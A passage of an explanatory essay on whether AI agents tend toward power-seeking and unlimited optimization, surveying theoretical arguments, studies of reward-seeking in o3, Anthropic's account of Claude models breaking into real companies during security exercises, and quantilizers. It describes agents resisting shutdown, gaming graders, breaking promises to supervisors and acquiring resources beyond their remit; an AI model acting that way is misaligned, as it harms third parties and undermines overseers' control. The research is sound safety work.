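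*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could also reinforce an agent's bad goal. The agent may behave well during training because it expects its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, and the high rewards it earns then strengthen the goal. If this happens, good behaviour in training is weak evidence about what the agent will do later. But the argument assumes that the agent has a bad goal and understands its situation, so we can't use it to estimate how often such goals arise.

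### Would a random agent seek power?

Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. The two are easy to confuse, but the first doesn't imply the second, and only the second is a prediction about how an AI system will behave. For example, being a billionaire would probably help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail.

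To test that claim, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. Every possible world has the same expected value to her, with values above and below it equally likely, and how much she values one world is independent of how much she values another. Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if only one of them gathers resources. Likewise, the warehouse robot is as likely to prefer shutdown to charging as the reverse. The three-quarters probability appears only when we group the three alternatives together.

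Gallow does find some biases. If her desires follow bell curves, Sia is more likely to choose actions with predictable results. She also tends to keep her current desires. Suppose she will choose between two prizes tomorrow, but can change her desires today so that she is certain to pick the first. If she keeps them, she gets whichever prize she likes better. She is then comparing the better of two random values with a single one, and if all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all.)

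The last bias is toward actions that allow more choices later, which resembles the tendency in the theorems. But Gallow shows that it differs from a desire to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. There are eleven possible plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. If she is equally likely to adopt any of them, she has a 10/11 chance of playing at least once and only about a 47% chance of surviving overall.

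It is also unclear what these biases would mean for people. Eliminating humanity might remove a threat to Sia's future choices, but other agents also create many of the choices she faces. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

This conclusion depends partly on letting Sia's random desires be about her own actions as well as their results. She may therefore dislike gathering resources as easily as she may benefit from having them. Gallow defends this choice because real agents can have such preferences. But an agent trained mainly on results may care much less about how it gets them, and resources would then be more attractive to it than to Sia.

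### From staying on to taking over

Even an agent that seeks power may not seek much of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, we need to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would have the wrong goals but wouldn't threaten anyone.

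Thorstad finds no such argument in the work of Turner and colleagues. They prove theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. They also define power as just the ability to achieve a range of goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

He is right that the theorems don't establish a takeover. Avoiding shutdown would still be a serious problem, because people might rely on switching off a system that misbehaves. Turner and colleagues make this point, and also say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

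Thorstad next objects to judging options by counting states. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Once the agent enters the network, it can never leave. If the warehouse robot can choose among 97 Dreamland states and its three other outcomes, 97% of randomly arranged goals favour Dreamland. We could then make most agents safe just by telling them about it. That may sound absurd, presumably because a clever agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same. But if so, we can't tell how attractive an option is by counting its states, and the same doubt applies to the states that made shutdown look unattractive.

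A defender can reply that charging, patrolling and sorting parcels differ in ways an agent might well care about, while 97 ways of counting sheep do not, so the states need weights that reflect real differences. This is sensible, but the weights would have to come from knowledge of how AI systems form goals, which the theorems don't supply. Without that knowledge, the answer depends on a choice the modeller makes, as with the ceiling in the factory model.

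Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a real agent by rearranging its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those values swapped would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. An AI system that learns from reasonably good data may be in a similar position.

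Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they respond that it may still be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is then about how reliable training is. Thorstad expects capable systems to learn values well enough, citing GPT-4o's refusal when he asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do as an agent with real opportunities to act.

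### Does counting goals tell us anything?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a broader objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly criticized the argument that trained systems will probably scheme against their developers because more goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. They replied that the same kind of reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn anything general.

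For example, suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs in its training photos, and we show it 20 new ones. There are 1,048,576 ways to label them, all compatible with perfect performance in training. Only 211 get at least 18 photos right. If every labelling were equally likely, the network would do that well about 0.02% of the time, but ordinary image classifiers routinely do. Training therefore strongly favours some possible behaviours over others.

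We could try to defend the argument by counting settings of the network's internal parameters instead of behaviours. A simple, general rule may correspond to far more settings than an arbitrary list of labels, which would help explain why networks generalize. But to apply this to power-seeking, we would need to know what share of the settings that training can reach produces agents that resist shutdown, and nobody has measured that. Cross and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they considered giving simpler goals more weight.

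This objection weakens the case for using three quarters as the probability for real systems, but it doesn't show that the true probability is lower. Training could favour agents that accept shutdown or agents that complete their tasks whatever gets in the way. A symmetric spread of goals is a reasonable starting assumption for somebody who knows nothing about an agent, but developers know a good deal about how they trained theirs.

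### When power is nearly absolute

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the power-seeking thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. He treats an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every distribution that another does and more, an expected utility maximizer with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position's range extends beyond the second's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

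This supports the idea that survival is useful for most goals, since a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. The same is true of gathering free information, which an agent can always ignore. But in real choices, gaining one option usually means giving up another.

Tarsney proves that we then can't always rank positions by power in a way that predicts which ones random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. In another, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

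| Agent's goal | Expected utility if it rules out an outcome | Expected utility if it raises an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't predict which position a random agent will prefer without knowing which kind of goal is more common.

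This problem disappears if one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected utility maximizer, whatever its goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good. An agent can have such power without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each of them could choose the toppings. But if agents want different things and refuse to give way, one agent's power is likely to reduce another's.

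How much an agent would risk for such power depends on what it can expect without it. Suppose the warehouse robot's four outcomes are equally likely if it does nothing, for an expected reward of 1.5. Trying to take full control earns 3 if it succeeds and 0, the worst outcome, if it fails, so the robot should try if the chance of success is above 50%. But if doing nothing already gives the robot a 90% chance of its favourite outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, its expected reward is 2.7, and it should try only if the chance of success is above 90%.

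Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power is risky. He assumes expected utility maximization throughout, but the argument doesn't require perfect choices, since an agent that makes occasional mistakes could still recognize the large advantage of near-absolute power. He doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open how hard it will be to train them not to seek power. But he says even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

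## Do trained AI systems move toward the limiting behaviour?

We can't learn how trained systems behave from theorems about ideal agents, so researchers have started to measure whether language models become more consistent, more single-minded or more focused on reward as they get larger or train for longer. Before extending any of these trends toward the limit, we need to know what was measured, what range the data cover, and whether something beyond that range could reverse the trend.

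### Consistent answers to short questions

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for the kind of consistency that coherence arguments predict. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Finally, they fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In their formula, the probability that a model prefers x to y is

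Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility fluctuates from one answer to the next, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If x is one unit better than y and both variances are 1, the model picks x 76% of the time. If both variances are 0.1, it picks x 99% of the time.

More capable models answered more decisively, and utility functions fitted their answers better. Circular preferences also became rarer. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. More capable models also rated gambles closer to their expected utility, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with an election.

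For a choice between two options, the Boltzmann optimizer from earlier picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−k·d)), where k is optimizing power and d is the difference in utility. Because utility has no natural unit, more decisive answers from larger models could reflect either a higher k or a larger d.

The method also hides some kinds of inconsistency. A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The method also asks each question in both orders and pools the answers. This is a sensible way to cancel out a bias toward the first option, but it makes a model that always answers "A" appear indifferent when it is ignoring the question.

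A model that answers consistently may not act consistently. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time. That share grew with capability, but the models were still only describing a choice, not acting on it.

On some questions, larger models didn't move toward the ideal agent. The researchers asked them to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later. A hyperbolic curve, which also describes many people's choices, fitted the larger models' answers better than an exponential one. Suppose an agent divides the value of money n months away by 1 + 0.1n. It prefers $109 in 13 months to $100 in 12 months, but a year later, if it still uses this rule, it prefers the $100. An agent like this can pay to make a plan and then pay again to undo it.

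Greater consistency didn't come with a general preference for power either. Larger models gave lower ratings to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion, and their ratings of other kinds of power showed no trend with size. Larger models did give lower ratings to outcomes in which their own preferences change, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

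### Scattered errors on long tasks

Choosing a letter is about the shortest task a model can do. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied longer ones, and measured how much of a model's error is the same every time. They used a standard decomposition:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the correct setting of a dial is 0. A machine that always sets it to 3 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A machine that picks 3 or −3 at random has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. We would expect bias from a system that steadily pursues the wrong goal, while variance looks more like a series of accidents.

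The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, coding and safety questions, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, but differences in difficulty don't fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared within single questions. Longer attempts at the same question were much less consistent than shorter ones and about equally accurate.

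The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest ones, the share of error from variance stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Networks of different sizes were also trained to copy an optimizer stepping toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias shrank faster than variance, so greater size helped the networks learn the target more than it helped them reach it consistently.

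Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently. This is also a limit argument, because it extends two falling curves beyond the data. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this conclusion depends on the training objective. Bias² and variance both start at 0.5. When the model is N times larger, bias² is 0.5·N^(−0.5) and variance is 0.5·N^(−0.2). The last column adds a constant error of 0.02 to represent training on a slightly wrong objective.

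| Size relative to the first model | Total error, correct objective | Share from variance, correct objective | Share from variance, flawed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 89% | 78% |
| 1 million | 0.03 | 98% | 61% |
| 1 billion | 0.008 | over 99% | 28% |

With a correct objective, errors become rare, and those that remain are almost purely random. With a flawed objective, the share of error from variance rises and then falls, because the model eventually gets very good at pursuing the wrong thing. Testing only the first two sizes would show growing incoherence in both cases.

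Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks had no serious flaws, and they worry that consistent error would come to dominate if an objective were badly specified. So their results are good evidence about how current models make mistakes on long tasks with a known right answer, but little evidence about Goodhart's law.

Random errors are also easier to correct. Averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't average over irreversible actions such as deleting a database. But allowing models more reasoning made most of them slightly more consistent, so there may be other ways to reduce variance.

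### Runaway behaviour that loses points

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports failures that look more like the behaviour of an unlimited optimizer. It tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple balancing tasks of 100 steps each, with ten runs of every task per model. The models mostly succeeded at keeping one quantity near a target. When they had to manage two independent quantities, they often did well for a while and then drove one of them far past its target.

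Each quantity had a target of 100. Adding a unit earned one point, but if the quantity was more than 10 away from its target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the difference. In one run, GPT-4o mini started adding 15 units to one quantity, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target. In that step it earned 325 points for adding units and lost 109,840 for overshooting.

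In another task, the models had ten units per step to divide between two totals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first total from step 11 onward. Its harvests over the whole run were worth about 254 points, but would have been worth about 337 if it had used the same units to finish with equal totals. In the final step, it gained less than one point from the harvest and lost 460 for the imbalance.

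These models pushed one quantity toward infinity, but they were optimizing the stated reward very badly. An unlimited optimizer would have taken the penalties into account and kept the quantities in balance. We therefore can't infer strong optimization just because one quantity keeps growing.

To explain the failures, Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy their own recent actions, fall back on maximization when uncertain, struggle to combine several objectives, or drift into an unusual internal state. Copying seems a good explanation for the run with ever larger additions, since a language model will readily continue the sequence 15, 20, 25 with 30. The researchers argue that the failures are too systematic to be mere incoherence. They are right that the failures follow patterns, though a model can follow a pattern without having a goal.

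The paper doesn't report how often the failures occurred. Some runs went well throughout, and the published tables show selected examples of failure. An explicit hint about balance improved performance on the second task but didn't eliminate failures. Both models date from 2024, and the experiment didn't compare models of different sizes, so the results don't show a trend over time or with model size.

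### Working for the grader

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. A model may therefore learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, we can't tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what models believe. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained the claims into the models because a model might have disbelieved them in a prompt or recognized a test.

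They used this method on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it would be honest and has to break that promise to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
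|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also tested beliefs about harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more often, on average, as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader. This suggests that the later versions weren't just more easily influenced by documents in general.

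Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. After this training, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This is probably the best evidence that training moves models toward one of the limits, an agent that cares only about its score. But it comes mainly from one training run, the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the promise test compares only two versions. The difference can't exceed 100 points, so the late version was already fairly close to the maximum on that test. The measure also shows whose preferences a model follows but not how far it would go to satisfy them. A model that always uses the grader's favourite quotation marks would get the maximum score without doing anything extreme.

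In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an AI with a reward-seeking motivation favours actions it believes will lead to high reward, but it need not have a coherent long-term goal.

Models can also be wrong about what earns reward. OpenAI describes a model that is given dangerous instructions it should refuse. The model may correctly recognize that its alignment is being tested but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. A model like this could become more devoted to reward and still behave erratically.

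### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will reward, can help in every task, while a habit that works in only one kind of task is reinforced only there. Suppose training has 1,000 rounds. If they all use the same task, a useful habit and reward-seeking could each be reinforced 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, a habit that helps in only one task is reinforced only ten times, but reward-seeking could still be reinforced 1,000 times.

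Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this kind of reasoning into a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

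*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking that is very rare initially can dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is initially, the more variety this takes, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log scale.

These models give a reason to expect the trend in o3 to appear in other systems, because developers want systems that can do many kinds of tasks. The trend could also be hard to reverse. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader gets the same score as a system that does what its developers intend, so training doesn't penalize the reward-seeker. But neither model can be used to predict how strongly a real system would pursue reward once it could act outside the tasks it trained on.

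### Reckless agents

Evidence from outside planned experiments is harder to interpret. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. They worked for 10 to 34 hours per run, without the safeguards of Anthropic's released models.

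Anthropic identified two problems. The models were reckless, meaning they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. They also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems around them were real. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

These agents were persistent but far from perfect maximizers. One attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and almost never questioned whether the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped once it realized its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

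In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 looked for money and accounts it needed for its next step. This fits the basic idea of instrumental convergence, but the model did not come close to seizing every resource within reach.

In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models were willing to do so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that more alignment training reduced it further on a separate test.

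This improvement doesn't contradict the trend in o3, because the o3 versions had no safety training. The improvement suggests that developers can work against whatever pressures ordinary training creates, at least for behaviour they know to look for. Anthropic's earlier testing had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

We can't estimate from the incidents how often such behaviour occurs. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July warning that the first three incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But its first scan, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million, so most of the transcripts probably offered no similar opportunity.

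### Approaching the limit, or failing in other ways?

The evidence is mixed. Larger models have more consistent preferences, and reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader. But models make more scattered errors on longer tasks, and the most dramatic runaway behaviour in *BioBlue* came from models that were needlessly losing points. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from Redwood Research, takes an intermediate view, describing current misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking, a group of motivations centred on doing well in training and evaluations.

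The findings can be reconciled because what a system aims at and how steadily it pursues that aim are separate properties. A model can rank 500 outcomes almost without contradiction when each answer is a single letter, yet fail to pursue a goal consistently over several hours of work. It can also come to aim more at a high score while remaining bad at getting one. The evidence therefore supports a forecast that more training will strengthen some of the tendencies in the limit arguments, but not that systems will soon behave like unlimited optimizers.

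Inconsistent systems aren't necessarily safe, either. If an agent takes a harmful action in 30% of attempts, independently each time, it has about a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Inconsistency would make it harder for an agent to carry out a long plan against its developers, but it offers little protection when a single action can do the damage.

An experiment could show which of the last two columns in the invented table is closer to the truth by giving a model a deliberately flawed objective on long tasks, increasing its capability, and repeating each task often enough to separate steady error from random error. None of these studies does all of this. The reward-model experiments described earlier used flawed objectives and strong optimization, but they scored single responses rather than long sequences of actions.

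A newer model's better score on a safety test could mean that it has better aims or that it has become better at working out what the test rewards, and more data alone won't show which. Højmark and colleagues found that when a prompt openly set the grader's preferences against the user's, one model chose the user because it thought graders would reward that choice.

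## Can an optimizer remove the constraint that a model leaves out?

Some constraints that a model leaves out are removable, meaning that the agent could itself weaken or escape them. For example, a model of a warehouse robot might leave out the manager who switches the robot off at night. Adding the manager makes the model more realistic, but a capable robot might hide the switch, talk the manager out of using it, or get another machine to carry on its work. Planck's constant, which keeps the energy in a warm box finite, is not removable because the light in the box can't change it.

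Once we have found a constraint that the model leaves out, we still have to ask whether a more capable agent could remove it. That depends on what keeps the constraint in place.

| Constraint | Examples | What a more capable agent could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Energy, heat, the speed of light | Get closer to them, but not past them |
| Internal limits | Bounded aims, limited search | Search further, change itself or build a successor |
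| Outside barriers | Competitors, laws, supervisors | Outcompete, persuade, evade or disable them |

### Ceilings far above human scale

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 logical operations a second. It would have to use the energy of its entire mass for computing, and it would run at about a billion degrees. A modern AI chip of similar weight performs very roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Even if we count each of these as 10,000 logical operations, the physical limit is more than 10^30 times higher. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, report that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, a 10^30-fold increase would take about 170 years.

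Nobody expects to build that computer, and other limits are lower. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, known as Landauer's limit. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough power for 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at that limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on this scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

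The Earth as a whole might reach a limit sooner. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computation keeps growing exponentially, the main bottleneck in the coming decades will be thermodynamics and the Earth's finite capacity for heat. If AI used 100 gigawatts and doubled its consumption every year, in about 20 years it would use as much power as the planet absorbs from the sun, roughly 1.2 × 10^17 watts. That could still run more than 700,000 human brains for every person alive. The waste heat would also make the planet unlivable for people long before it stopped the machines. Growth would end earlier only if people could stop it, so part of this physical limit is in practice an outside barrier.

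Everything real is finite, but a distant limit makes a conclusion moderate only if the conclusion grows slowly as the limit rises. Expected winnings in the St. Petersburg game grow so slowly with the bank's wealth that they stay modest even if the bank is astronomically rich, whereas the badly modelled factory produces as much as its limit allows. An agent that takes every resource within reach is like the factory, because a finite supply limits how much it takes but doesn't stop it from taking everything it can reach.

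Physical limits rule out a perfect maximizer, as Grace observed. Even the one-kilogram computer would need around 10^32 years to check every combination of 300 yes-or-no facts. But chess programs beat the best human players without checking every possible game. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that growth in finite systems usually slows long before it becomes infinite. They add that nobody knows when AI research that AI is speeding up will slow down.

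### Limits that fade as computing gets cheaper

Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality describes agents with limited information, computing power and time. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies it to AI agents and suggests judging a decision by whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew and could do. Such an agent may satisfice, which means accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) shows that in some games, an algorithm that only checks whether a player can reach a given score is much faster than one that looks for the best possible score.

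An agent that satisfices only to save effort will search further as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and after ten years the same money would buy about a million times as much computing. A developer who now picks the best of 1,000 responses could then pick the best of a billion, which raises the KL divergence from about 6 nats to about 20. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the true score would drop from its peak of 1.25 to 0.49. A flawed measure can therefore seem safe only because nobody can yet afford to optimize it hard enough to expose the flaw.

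Designers can also build in limits deliberately. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes AI tools that do a bounded amount of computation and stop when they find an answer or run out of time, and calls it very plausible that people could build highly advanced systems by combining such tools. Cheaper computing doesn't remove such limits, though the paper also says that some people may want systems without them.

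### Sampling from the top instead of maximizing

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to limit optimization, which she called a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, summarizes the proposal. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that we trust, such as the actions a competent person might take. It ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from the original distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions the person might take.

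Suppose a quantilizer has to cut a factory's energy bill, and its trusted distribution describes what experienced managers would do. One manager in a million would switch off the safety systems, which cuts the bill more than anything else. A maximizer would do this every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it at most one time in 10,000.

The proof is short. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and c(a) its cost, which can't be negative.

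1. The top fraction has a total probability of q. To make it add up to 1, we divide each probability in it by q.
2. Every action in the top fraction therefore has a new probability P(a) = γ(a)/q. Actions outside it have probability zero, and an action on the boundary falls somewhere in between. So P(a) is never more than γ(a)/q.
3. Multiplying by the costs and adding up gives

Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

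The expected harm is at most 1/q times the original. If the original was one in a million, on a scale where a disaster counts as 1, then q = 0.01 gives at most one in 10,000. The designers don't need to know which actions are dangerous, because the proof works whatever harm each action does.

No other method with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. If a method made some action more than 100 times as likely as before, and that action accounted for all the cost, the expected cost would rise more than a hundredfold. So any method that guarantees at most a hundredfold rise must keep every action within the cap, and it gets the most expected utility by assigning probability to the best actions first, up to the cap on each.

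The KL penalty has no such cap. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed reward, a model made one kind of response ten million times as likely with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence picks from the top 86% of responses and makes no response more than 1.16 times as likely. The cap also helps when the agent's values have a narrow spike. If the spike covers one state in a trillion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten billion chance of landing on it, even if it can locate the spike exactly.

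### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee is only useful if the trusted distribution is very safe. If 1% of ordinary actions are harmful and also score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks one of them. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee and a similar weakness. It can't make any response more than n times as likely, but if 1% of responses are harmful and score highest, the best of 100 is harmful 63% of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes reducing this risk by subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual responses.

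A quantilizer can also miss the hidden benefits of ordinary actions. Suppose half of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half do a hidden harm of 1,000. For a person who acts normally, these cancel out on average. But if the actions that score highest on the measure all come from the harmful half, the quantilizer does 1,000 of harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that quantilizers have the best guarantee when there is a limit on how far the measure can underrate an action. If there is no limit on hidden benefits or hidden harms, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

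Carey also tested quantilizers on three games, with recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned its reward for being as far right as possible, and an ordinary optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill. The quantilizers beat the optimizers on the true goal in all three games, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in a game about a hopping robot. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. The networks only approximated ideal quantilizers, and there were 380 recordings of pinball, so the top 1% was about four games.

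MIRI reports that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes ten separate decisions, a given sequence of choices can become up to 10^20 times as likely as before. If the harm from each decision adds up, this isn't a problem, because the total is still at most 100 times the original. But the harm may come from the combination, as when ten small trades together crash a market. To keep the whole sequence within a factor of 100, the quantilizer would have to choose from the top 63% each time, which is hardly optimizing. It could instead rank complete ten-step plans, but the number of plans grows very quickly.

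Nobody can write down exactly what a trustworthy person would do, so the trusted distribution would probably come from a model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters for agents with a KL penalty. In a new situation, a good imitator must give some probability to things the person would never do. For example, it can't rule out that the person will behave normally until some unprecedented event and maximize reward from then on. If describing that change takes 200 extra bits, the imitator must give this hypothesis at least 2^−200 times the weight of the one without the change. After the event, the agent can switch to nearly perfect reward maximization for a total penalty of about 200 bits (139 nats), however long it goes on. More training data hardly helps, because there is nearly always some simple event that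 hasn't happened yet.

A quantilizer is less exposed to this, since it can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the imitator does. But the bound on its harm is relative to the imitator, which may be much more dangerous than the person it imitates. When Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, the results were bad but not catastrophic. In theory, an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure could avoid the problem, but nobody can yet build one at a large enough scale to test it.

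Developers may also decide that limits like these reduce performance too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers limiting how much an AI system optimizes while in use, but says this conservative optimization probably won't be worth the lost performance. It presents myopic training, in which the agent doesn't plan for later rewards, as more promising, though a highly powerful agent could still exploit its overseers' approval.

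### Would a modest agent stay modest?

An agent with modest aims might still build or become a maximizer. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. The agent might reach that level by following a complicated plan, or by turning itself into a maximizer that would work out the details. If the agent can easily rewrite itself, the second option could be simpler.

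One commenter on the post gives the example of Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so beforehand she expects only 8.5. A maximizer would refuse them to get ten, and so would expect nine beforehand. Sally can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximizer.

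Other commenters objected that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she can choose a whole strategy in advance, because she can plan to refuse the nine. They're right, but she then behaves like a maximizer anyway. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no such reason to change.

A satisficer's behavior also depends on how it is defined. One that only needs an expected total of nine paperclips would accept a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected total is ten. An agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would reject this gamble, but it is a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Like the agent guarding the house, it might use more and more resources to make its nine paperclips more certain.

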